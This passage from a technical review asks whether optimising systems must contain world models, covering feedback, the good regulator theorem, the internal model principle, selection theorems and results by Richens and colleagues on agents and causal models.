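Flint compares optimising systems in three ways. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance, and how large, a system can withstand. A robot moving a ball to the bottom of a valley can lift it over a barrier that would stop a ball rolling on its own. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. The robot and ball divide clearly, but a tree does not, although it grows towards its full size even after someone cuts it down at the base of the trunk. Retargetability is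 whether a tiny change can give the system a different target and leave it just as robust. Altering a few bits of the robot's memory might make it push the ball uphill.

Flint suggests that retargetability may point to something like an agent. Retargetability separates the robot from the ball, but a thermostat with a dial is also easy to retarget. Flint does not claim that every optimising system is an agent, and explicitly says that a tree is not a goal-directed agent. *Defining optimization* describes a system that merely settles into a stable state as "boring optimization", because people usually care about optimisation that is surprising or impressive.

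### Acting without correction

A darts player can't correct a dart already in the air, but is plainly an agent. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave a similar example of a snake that strikes at a frog so quickly that signals from its eyes probably could not reach its muscles in time to change the movement. They classed this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They tried to reconcile the two claims by saying that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". Looking at the dartboard before throwing would satisfy that condition, but it is not a feedback loop, because the throw has not yet had any effects.

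The feedback loop in darts spans many throws. The player sees where each dart lands and adjusts the next one, and their aim depends on thousands of earlier misses. This is a good reply for darts, but it is less convincing for someone who makes a will, because they will never see whether anyone carries it out and can only draw on what they learned from pursuing other goals. In the snake's case, some of the correction may have happened over generations, as snakes that missed left fewer offspring. If that counts, the loop that matters may no longer be operating in the system.

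Heating can also work without feedback. A controller could read only an outdoor thermometer, calculate that the cold will lower the room's temperature by 10 degrees, and supply exactly 10 degrees of warming. This would keep the room at the right temperature without ever measuring it. But if someone then opened a window and the room lost another 2 degrees, it would stay 2 degrees too cold until they closed it. Feedback is therefore not necessary for reaching a goal, but without it a system has to get everything right in advance, which is very hard when circumstances are varied and unpredictable.

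### Goals that are missing or out of reach

People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, but something that doesn't exist can't send back signals to guide a search, as the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 (recounted by Lee and McShea). Impossible goals cause similar trouble for Nagel's account, which requires a system to be able to adjust itself to reach its goal.

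Scheffler's objection works against the 1943 wording, which relies on signals from the goal, but feedback can come from elsewhere. An alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone can test each new substance, find that it does not turn lead into gold, and try another recipe. The feedback comes from the test results, which the alchemist compares with an idea of what the stone would do. Likewise, a thermostat with an underpowered heater may never get the room to 20 degrees, but it can still compare the room's temperature with its setting.

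The writer Stephen Downes quotes researchers who similarly hold that markers for goals, not the goals themselves, start and stop goal-directed actions. The bacteria in Lee and McShea's data fit this description well because they were swimming towards a chemical that attracts them but that they can't use as food.

Moving the comparison inside the system deals with missing goals, but the system then needs both a feedback loop and something that serves as a standard of success, such as the thermostat's setting or the alchemist's idea of the stone. *E. coli* may not have such a standard, since it only checks whether conditions are improving.

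## Does a good regulator need a model of what it regulates?

A heater that reads only an outdoor thermometer can keep a room at the right temperature, but whoever set it up had to know how much the weather cools the room. The cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved something similar about regulators in general in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They concluded that a brain, insofar as it is an efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. If they were right, good enough regulation would be evidence that a system has part of the internal structure people expect of an agent.

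Conant and Ashby considered error correction an inferior way to regulate, because something has to go wrong first. If a cow's blood cools, its brain makes its body produce more heat. But in an icy wind, the cow's skin senses the cold, and its body produces the extra heat before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby's theorem is mainly about regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance in this way.

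It involves three variables. *S* is the state of the system, which varies at random, *R* is the regulator's action, and *Z* is the outcome, which depends only on *S* and *R*. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is optimal if it makes the entropy of *Z* as low as possible, where entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

*H*(*Z*) = Σ *p*(*z*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*(*z*))

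The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from *S* to *R*, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state.

To prove this, suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall, because shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one makes the outcomes less spread out. So an optimal regulator can vary its action in a given state only if the outcome stays the same. Always taking one of those actions then makes the regulator simpler without changing the outcome.

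### A room in three kinds of weather

Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally common, and a regulator can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. The table shows how many degrees the room ends up above or below its set temperature.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Mild | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Hot | +10 | +5 | 0 |

If the regulator never does anything, the outcomes −5, 0 and +5 are equally likely and the entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it acts correctly on mild and hot days but tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat the room, the temperature is right five times out of six and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. Heating on every cold day reduces the entropy to zero.

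Only one rule achieves this, because 0 is the only outcome that appears in all three rows. The best regulator takes a different action in each kind of weather, so someone who saw only its actions could work out what the weather was. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system in this sense.

### The gap between the title and the theorem

Suppose the room has a gas fire and an electric heater that provide the same warmth. A regulator that tossed a coin to choose between them on cold days would still be optimal, but its action would no longer be a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, and called these "unnecessarily complex". They meant only that these regulators are needlessly random. Imran Thobani points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) that a regulator without randomness could be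 harder to build.

The theorem also requires very little of a model. In one of Thobani's examples, a golfer putts on ground that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. A putter fixed at an angle of 63 degrees is then an optimal, deterministic regulator. Its angle counts as a model because a constant is still a mapping from the hole's position, but the angle carries no information about where the hole is.

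Low entropy doesn't require a good outcome. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (about 177°C).

John Wentworth called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a piece of mathematics. His *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) makes two main objections. First, a regulator that merely copies its input to its output would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. Second, the proof assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, leaving nothing to infer.

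### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth first repaired the theorem for a regulator that sees only some evidence *X* about the state *S* and tries to maximise expected utility. If two pieces of evidence support the same probabilities for *S*, the same actions are best in both cases, and a regulator that doesn't vary its actions needlessly will act the same way. It therefore behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities, P(*S* | *X*), and used only those to choose its action, though it need not actually calculate them. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which extends the result to regulators that minimise entropy, stresses that these theorems describe a regulator's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure.

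His second repair does address what is inside the regulator. The regulator first receives the evidence *X* but can keep only a summary of it, *M*. It then receives further information *Y*, which determines the task it faces, and must choose its action using only *M* and *Y*.

For example, suppose a controller receives a weather forecast in the evening and learns only in the morning what its job will be. If the job is always to decide whether to heat a greenhouse, it only needs to store "heat" or "don't heat". But if it might have to accept or refuse a bet on snow at any odds, it has to store the probability of snow, because a bet that costs 60.5 cents and pays a dollar if it snows is worth taking when that probability is 61% but not when it is 60%.

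Wentworth proves that *M* must then correspond exactly to P(*S* | *X*) if the regulator acts optimally, it stores as little information as possible, and any two different sets of probabilities lead to different best actions in some task. The regulator would act wrongly in some task if *M* merged two different sets of probabilities, and it would store more than it needed if *M* separated two pieces of evidence that supported the same probabilities.

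This is a much better reason to expect a model inside the system, because the early evidence can affect the action only through *M*. But Wentworth assumes that the regulator has such a memory and proves only what it must contain. Real systems are rarely optimal and often store more than they need. Another limitation is that *M* holds probabilities for the state of the system, which may not be enough to predict what every possible action would do.

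### What the summing controller models

*The internal model principle of control theory* (Francis and Wonham, 1976) sets out control theory's version of the claim. The heater that sums past errors is a simple example. If the cold is constant, the heater's stored sum also stays constant once the error is zero. The controller "models" the weather only in that its stored sum follows the same rule of change as the cold.

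This explains why the controller fails when the room loses another degree every hour, since its output would have to keep rising with no error to drive it. A controller that also sums the first sum can produce that output, because the first sum settles at a constant value and the second then rises steadily. To handle a smooth daily cycle of warmth and cold, the controller would need a part that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

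In a later paper of the same title, Wonham (2018) distinguishes two claims. If a controller regulates perfectly and its only outside input is the error, it must contain a model of whatever generates the disturbance. If regulation must also stay perfect when the system's parameters change slightly, the controller needs both error feedback and a model. For example, if a burner lost a tenth of its power, the heater with the outdoor thermometer would leave the room a degree too cold, but a summing controller would make up the lost heat.

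*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines what the principle assumes. In its version, one system models another if the larger system's states can be merged in a way that respects how both systems change. A 12-hour clock models the hours of the day in this sense. Moving from 15:00 to 16:00 and then reading the clock gives four o'clock, and so does reading the clock at 15:00 and moving its hand on by an hour.

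They need four assumptions to show that a controller models its environment:

- The environment runs by itself, as the weather does whether or not anyone heats the room.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller runs by itself, without needing any input.
- Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

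Baltieri and colleagues find the last assumption hard to motivate. Without it, they can show only that the controller models the whole system, including the controller itself. The assumption that the controller stops needing input is also strong. If gusts of wind keep disturbing a room that has to stay between 19 and 21 degrees, the controller must keep responding even while the temperature is within that range. So only rather idealised regulators fit the principle exactly.

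Even when the assumptions hold, a system may not use its model. Thobani imagines a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave leaves a rock either up the beach or on the seabed, depending on its height, and the rock's radioactive decay serves as a clock. The rock's position and the clock together show whether the current wave is high or low, so the rock's states can be sorted into two groups that alternate with the waves. The rock therefore meets the principle's criteria for a model, but it doesn't use the supposed model for anything. Thobani argues that a genuine model must make predictions that guide what a system does.

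The summing controllers come closer to this. If someone reset the simple heater's sum to zero on a cold day, the room would cool until the controller had built the sum up again. If the thermometer of the controller with two sums broke and kept reporting zero error, the controller's output would keep rising by a degree an hour, which would be right as long as the weather kept to its pattern. This controller has stored something about how the weather changes and acts on it, but it could not use this to compare plans.

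### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. It avoids the strong assumptions by changing what it means to have a model.

In this account, the agent and its environment are two machines coupled in the same kind of loop as a policy and its environment. The agent has internal state *x*, and the environment has state *y*. An observer chooses a good set, which contains the pairs (*x*, *y*) that count as success. Success may depend on the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or on the agent, such as its body temperature. Some readings equate the good set with survival. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, which is a non-empty collection of good pairs that the two machines never leave once they are in it.

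A small thermostat shows how this works. When it is on, the room warms by one degree per step, and when it is off the room cools by one degree. Its sensor then reports whether the room is below, at or above 20 degrees. The thermostat switches on if the room is below 20, switches off if it is above, and otherwise stays as it is. If temperatures from 19 to 21 are good, the system can cycle through four pairs for ever:

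(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19)

These pairs form a regulating set. The next step is to list the environment states that occur with each internal state:

ψ(*x*) = all *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in the regulating set

Here ψ(on) is {19, 20} and ψ(off) is {20, 21}. Virgo and colleagues interpret these sets as beliefs. When the thermostat is on, an observer can treat it as believing that the room is 19 or 20 degrees.

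For the interpretation to be consistent, the beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 degrees and that the heating was on would expect 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then reported a temperature above 20, they would conclude that it was 21. The thermostat has now switched off, so its attributed belief is "20 or 21". This is less precise, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget information, as long as it does not rule out a state that its earlier belief and the new observation leave open.

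Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when it has a consistent interpretation of this kind in which it always believes that its goal is being met. The proof matches the two definitions part by part:

1. The machines never leave the regulating set exactly when the beliefs update consistently. Both conditions mean that if a pair is in the set, the next pair is too.
2. The regulating set is non-empty exactly when at least one internal state has a belief that leaves some possibility open.
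3. Every pair in the regulating set is good exactly when, in every internal state, each environment state that the agent considers possible is one in which its goal is met.

The theorem is so general because the belief map and the regulating set contain the same information in different forms. This also limits what we can learn from it about how a regulator works. Its definition of a good regulator requires only that the system can stay in the good set after a suitable start, not that it can recover from disturbances originating outside the two machines.

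### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop holding a door open has only one internal state, so the theorem attributes to it one unchanging belief, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the doorstop. A rock blocking a pipe has the same kind of model.

A detective is at the other extreme. As they question witnesses and check alibis, their internal state changes and the set of possible culprits shrinks. The model that the theorem attributes to them should reflect what they know about the case. The thermostat is in between, since the theorem attributes two beliefs to it and it switches between them as the room's temperature changes. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, which one would need to distinguish a system like the detective from one like the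 doorstop.

Even a highly non-trivial model of this kind would not show that a system plans. A giant look-up table has to keep track of its current row, which records everything it has observed. An observer could interpret that record as a detailed belief about the environment, updated with every observation. Wentworth's storage condition would usually exclude the table, because the table distinguishes between histories even when they support the same probabilities.

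### A part of the system or a way of reading it?

Virgo and colleagues hold that a model is partly supplied by an observer, who decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. Different choices can produce different beliefs. They also hold, following Dennett, that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. Thobani argues that a pattern is not enough, because a mapping that the system cannot use does not explain its success.

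The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an internal state can be a cause even if an observer has to interpret it. In the small thermostat, "on" is a physical state that makes the room warmer. The set {19, 20} comes from pairing that state with a particular room, and would be different if the same thermostat were in a room that warmed two degrees at a time.

An intervention can test whether the attributed belief helps to explain what the system does. Suppose someone forces the thermostat's switch to "on" when the room is already at 21 degrees. The thermostat will heat the room to 22, although heating would have been right only if the room had been colder, say at 19. The state that the observer reads as a belief therefore controls the heating even when the belief is false. The doorstop can't be tested this way because it has no other internal state to put it in. Passing the test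 requires much less than a world model, since the thermostat doesn't predict what would happen if it did something else.

### Robots without maps

In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that had no central map of their surroundings. One layer of control turned the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. If an obstacle moved, the robot did not have to correct a map, because its sensors would pick up the new position. Brooks rejected the traditional view in AI that a system needs an objective model of the world in which it identifies and tracks separate objects. He later remarked that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all, according to Jordanous's history *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), which shares its title with Brooks's best-known paper.

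The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler vehicles. In one, a light sensor on each side drives the wheel on the opposite side. Light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle steers towards the light. Randall Beer evolved small simulated neural networks to move a body from side to side, catching falling circles and avoiding falling diamonds. He explained their success by how the network, body and object affected one another, not by an internal picture of the object.

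These machines are a problem for the slogan that every good regulator must be a model, but they don't refute the theorems. The older theorems apply only to regulators that minimise entropy or regulate perfectly, and none of these machines has to do either. Virgo and colleagues' theorem would apply to any of them that reliably stayed within a good set, but the researchers expect many such systems to fall between the doorstop and the detective. Braitenberg's vehicle, for instance, needs no internal information except the current strength of the light on each side.

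Wentworth's conditions help explain why Braitenberg's vehicle can manage with so little. Wentworth's regulator needs a memory because the evidence is gone by the time it learns what to do. The vehicle can sense the lamp for as long as it needs to, so it gains nothing by storing the lamp's position. If someone switched the lamp off and the vehicle still had to reach it, the vehicle would need some record of where the lamp had been.

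## Does general competence require a world model?

Braitenberg's vehicle can manage with very little information partly because it has only one thing to do. A system that pursues many different goals, or that has to keep succeeding after its surroundings change, may need to know far more. Researchers have tried to prove this with selection theorems, which take a set of possible systems and show what structure those that perform well enough have in common. The selection might represent evolution, training, or an engineer rejecting designs that fail.

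John Wentworth hopes for a selection theorem showing that a system that steers robustly has a world model and a search process. He wants the probability that it has them to approach one as the system gets larger or optimises more strongly. The robustness requirement excludes cases like Flint's automated attack on the Linux kernel, or a virus that makes people everywhere cough until immune systems adapt.

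Wentworth gives the good regulator theorem no credit because he wants internal structure, not just matching behaviour. He would also reject a proof that assumes the environment has no hidden state, because everyday environments have a lot of it. A disproof has to meet a higher standard than a proof, because the claim could fail in one very general mathematical framework and still hold in the real world, which has much more regularity than an arbitrary program.

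### Filtering policies by performance

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair works out what a theorem of this kind would need. It would start with a varied class of environments and a class of policies, with every policy run in every environment for a time *T*. Altair then discards every policy whose overall performance falls more than *ε* short of the ideal. Giant look-up tables pass this test, so Altair also discards policies whose descriptions are longer than some limit *L*. This excludes the tables, because a table is about the longest description that a behaviour can have. A ten-line program can do only a limited amount, so Altair would make *L* at least as long as the description of some true agent.

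Let *A*(*π*) be the degree of agent structure in a policy *π*, with perhaps one for an ideal agent and zero for a table. The theorem would supply a function *f* such that every surviving policy satisfies

*A*(*π*) ≥ *f*(*T*, *ε*, *L*)

Ideally *f* would approach one as *T* grows and *ε* and *L* shrink. One could then calculate the minimum agent structure a network must have from its size, how long it had run and how well it had done.

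Nobody can prove this yet, because nobody has defined *A*. Excluding tables also leaves some policies that aren't agents. A table for adding any two ten-digit numbers needs 10<sup>20</sup> rows, while the column method taught in school takes only a few lines and isn't an agent either. The proof would have to be limited to environments in which planning helps. Altair would be just as interested in a disproof, meaning a policy that performs robustly well with no agent-like structure.

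Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether a policy that performs well must contain information about how its environment works. Studying this doesn't require a definition of agent structure, but the question leaves out the search process.

### Succeeding after the environment changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. They model the environment as a causal graph, in which the agent observes some variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on that decision and on the state of the environment. The changes are interventions, such as fixing a variable or shifting its value, and mixtures of interventions, each applied with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions.

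Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether the grass in the sprinkler example will be green. It knows that a gardener will either paint the grass green, with probability *r*, or turn the sprinkler off. Grass turns green 30% of the time when the sprinkler is off, so the probability of green grass is *r* + 0.3(1 − *r*). This passes one half when *r* is 2/7, or about 29%. An optimal agent therefore bets against green grass when *r* is below 2/7 and on green grass when *r* is above it. An observer who didn't know the 30% figure could calculate it from the value of *r* at which the agent changes its bet.

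Richens and Everitt proved that this works in general. If an agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that affect its utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much an outcome varies but never its average. If the agent's regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered graph may lack some weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

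Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. To judge which patients are most at risk without experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to reveal less of the causal structure. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, so it covers diagnoses and bets but not a thermostat or a chess player, whose actions change what happens next. Richens and Everitt think they could remove this assumption.

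### Reading a model from an agent's bets

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability. If you know all these probabilities, you can predict how any plan is likely to turn out, so Richens and colleagues count a sufficiently accurate set of estimates of them as a world model.

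The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and outputs an action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

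Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The goal depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence it can handle. The failure rate *δ* limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy on every goal of depth *n* or less. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve one of these goals half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

The theorem is that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error that satisfies

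|estimate − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for *n* = 51 and 0.0105 for *n* = 5,001, so making the goals about a hundred times deeper reduces the maximum error tenfold. Even an agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best policy would reveal the probability to within about 0.032 at a depth of 5,001. With *δ* back at 0.1, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.001 could be almost 0.0007 at that depth. This is large relative to the probability itself, so even a very capable agent may know little about rare transitions.

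In the proof, the agent has to bet. Suppose pulling a sticky lever opens a hatch with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to find out that probability.

1. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can press a red button, then pull the lever 100 times and have the hatch open at most *k* times. Or it can press a blue button, then pull the lever 100 times and have the hatch open more than *k* times.
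2. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. After that it can only keep returning to the lever and pulling it, because it has no control over whether the hatch opens.
3. The observer starts with a low value of *k*, raises it one step at a time, and notes when the agent changes from blue to red.

Blue has a 54% chance of success at *k* = 29, and red has a 55% chance at *k* = 30, so an optimal agent switches its bet from blue to red at 30. Richens and colleagues' formula then gives an estimate of (30 − ½)/100, or 0.295. Each pull adds two subgoals, one for getting to the lever and one for the result, and the button adds one more, so 100 pulls require a goal depth of 201.

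A less capable agent might change its bet at a different point, but not very far away. If *δ* is one half, the agent can choose the worse bet only when that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it must change its bet between 28 and 32.

The observer uses only the agent's first action for each goal and never looks inside the agent, so the method works for any agent that meets the conditions, whatever its design or training. The result also implies that no agent can reliably achieve deep goals in an environment that is too complicated or unpredictable for anyone to learn its transition probabilities.

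### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, and the researchers looked at average regret instead.

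The method still worked well. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the agents kept their average regret to 4%. With bets of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Raising the depth to 600 lowered the best-trained agents' error only to 0.031.

The agents' own knowledge seems to have limited the method's accuracy. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03. The method therefore appears to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

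However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment confirms that an observer can recover a model from actions alone when the agent has one. It doesn't test the more surprising implication of the theorem, that an agent trained without an explicit model would still acquire a model.

### How little a narrow goal requires

Richens and colleagues also proved that myopic agents, which only have to achieve goals that must come true immediately after their first action, need no world model. To act optimally, a myopic agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If the left lever opens the hatch more often than the right one, the agent pulls the left lever, whether the probabilities are 20% and 10% or 90% and 80%. No method could use the agent's choices to put any limits on the individual probabilities.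 An observer can learn more from deeper goals because they allow a probability to be compared with a series of fixed thresholds, not just with the probability for another action.

A policy can still contain some information about its environment without containing a full model. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They thought Richens and colleagues' goals were rather unnatural, so they considered an agent that maximises a single reward over time. The observer knows the reward but not how the environment works, and initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. If there are *N* states and *m* actions, learning the optimal policy gives the observer exactly *N* log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits of information about the environment, for any reward that isn't the same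 in every state.

In an environment with 20 states and five actions, pursuing this reward optimally requires about 46 bits of information. Writing down one of the five actions for each state also takes 46 bits, so a list with 20 entries contains all the information required. A full model of the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities.

Many agents fall between these extremes. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues proved in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) that an agent which can achieve a set of intended results described in language must have a partial model of the world. A robot arm's model might cover picking up a block beside its gripper, but not reaching for one across the room. In their tabletop experiments, planning with a partial model earned higher rewards than planning with a full one, because there were fewer actions to search.

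How much of a world model a system needs therefore depends on what it has to do. A swimming bacterium has to do very little, so anyone who counts it as an agent can't also require every agent to have a full world model.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and can always see the state of its environment. They left open what would happen without the second assumption, which Wentworth had already ruled out. Two later papers relax both assumptions.

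*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that the result still holds for agents that choose at random, provided that *δ* is less than one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons will always do at least half as well as the best policy, so if *δ* were one half, it would qualify as capable even though you could learn nothing about the hatch from its choices. Below one half, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the difference is large enough. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the guarantee is weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise.

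Cifuentes also proved the result for agents that can't see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same. The proof depends on how the goals are defined. They concern the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. They also have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually pull the lever 100 times. The agent only has to get its opening bet right. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if there were a penalty for taking longer. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent in a world where every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

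The goals can also be simpler. A goal that requires the hatch to open exactly 30 times in 100 pulls allows about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> different sequences of results. Cifuentes found that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as the hatch opening several times in a row or staying shut several times in a row. In the earlier example, an optimal agent would bet on the hatch staying shut three times in a row (34%) over its opening once (30%), but on its opening once over its staying shut four times in a row (24%). Those two choices alone show that the probability of the hatch opening on a given pull is between about 0.28 and 0.32. For an agent that doesn't randomise, the error from goals like these shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original theorem.

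### Average performance and memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that an agent do well on average over a set of bets. Suppose an event has a probability of 80%. An agent that bets against it one time in ten will win 74% of the time, which is 7.5% less often than the best policy. So an average regret of 7.5% on bets like this means that the agent chooses the wrong side one time in ten. Regret is much less informative for events close to 50%, because choosing the wrong side barely lowers the chance of winning. The tests must therefore include plenty of events that are clearly likely or unlikely.

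This is a more realistic standard than success at every goal, but it guarantees less. In the original theorem, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, even if the failure rate stays the same. In Nayebi's version, the bound on the error stops shrinking at a level that depends on the average regret.

Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of their environment, and avoids Cifuentes's difficulty by using bets about future observations. Simple bets for or against an event don't reveal its exact probability, because an optimal agent will bet on the event whether the probability is 60% or 90%. An observer also has to offer a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which the agent starts to prefer the lottery reveals the event's probability. The observer can do this for each future event of interest, after any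 history.

His result about memory concerns the agent's internal state more directly. Suppose a mouse passes a sign showing whether the cheese is to the left or right, then reaches a junction that looks the same either way. If the sign is correct 80% of the time, a mouse that remembers it can find the cheese 80% of the time. A mouse whose memory is the same after either sign must behave the same way after either, so if the signs are equally common, it will succeed only half the time. Its regret is 37.5%, and any mouse with lower regret must remember something about the sign.

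Nayebi proved more generally that if an agent's memory doesn't distinguish histories that call for confident but opposite bets, the agent's regret can't fall below a certain level. This resembles Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, in which a regulator must store a summary of early evidence. But Nayebi's theorem doesn't assume that the agent is optimal or that it stores as little as possible.

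Nayebi also concludes that if the tests fall into separate groups, the memory must keep the distinctions that matter for each group. He calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't guarantee the separation into parts that Wentworth wants, because the memory could still mix all this information together. The causal knowledge that an observer can recover is also limited. For example, an agent might know that each of two medicines cures half of all patients without knowing whether they would cure the same patients.

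In all these results, the agent needs only the knowledge that the tests require. Richens and colleagues give an example in which succeeding at new goals takes less knowledge than coping with changes to the environment. Suppose two variables always change together. An agent can plan well if it can predict both, even without knowing which causes the other. But if someone intervened on one, the agent would need to know whether the other would change too.

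### Storing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A pair of scales illustrates the difference. If you put a stone in one pan and add one-gram weights to the other until the scales tip, you can find the stone's weight, but the scales don't store that number or calculate with it. Similarly, an observer can recover a probability from the point where an agent changes its bet, even if nothing inside the agent resembles a list of probabilities.

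An agent could meet the theorem's conditions without an explicit model, so the theorem is compatible with much of what Brooks said about robots without maps. But it conflicts with the idea that a very general agent could avoid learning how its environment works.

A look-up table can also satisfy these theorems. Nayebi notes that the number of bets in the proof is roughly *n* times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 20 states, five actions and 100 thresholds for each transition, that makes 200,000 bets. A machine could store the right first action for each bet, along with a list of 400 directions showing which action to take in each state to reach each other state. It would then do as well as possible on all these goals from a given starting state, and an observer could recover all the transition probabilities from its behaviour.

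This machine contains a world model in the theorem's sense. Its entries for the hatch change from blue to red at 30, which indirectly encodes the probability 0.3. But if you gave it a goal that wasn't on its list, it would have no entry to look up, whereas a planner with the same probabilities could work out what to do.

If the machine had to handle every possible goal up to a given depth, it would need vastly more table entries. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a real agent with such general abilities must use something more compact than a table. But this argument about size isn't part of the theorem, and Flint's program, which samples possible worlds, shows that it doesn't imply modelling and planning are separate.

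A world model isn't sufficient for agency either. A weather simulator may contain a detailed model of the atmosphere, but it doesn't steer the weather towards anything.

One can test whether a system uses its model by changing the model and checking whether its plans change. If a planner stores the hatch's probability as a single number, changing it from 0.3 to 0.6 should affect every plan that involves the hatch. In the table, the same change would require rewriting 30 separate bets, and rewriting only one would not affect the others. This test requires access to the system's internals, which the theorems are designed not to need. An observer without that access can instead change the environment, for example by oiling the lever so that the hatch opens more often, and see whether the system changes its plans once it has had a chance to notice.

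## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Such a system does what it does because of what its actions achieve. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

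The definition is an attempt to make precise Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent. Unlike compression-based definitions, it depends on what a system would do under other conditions and not only on what it did.

Even a rock is an agent in a trivial sense, because we can assign it a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) therefore counts an agent as non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two versions of the world's rules.

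### Rules that respond to other rules

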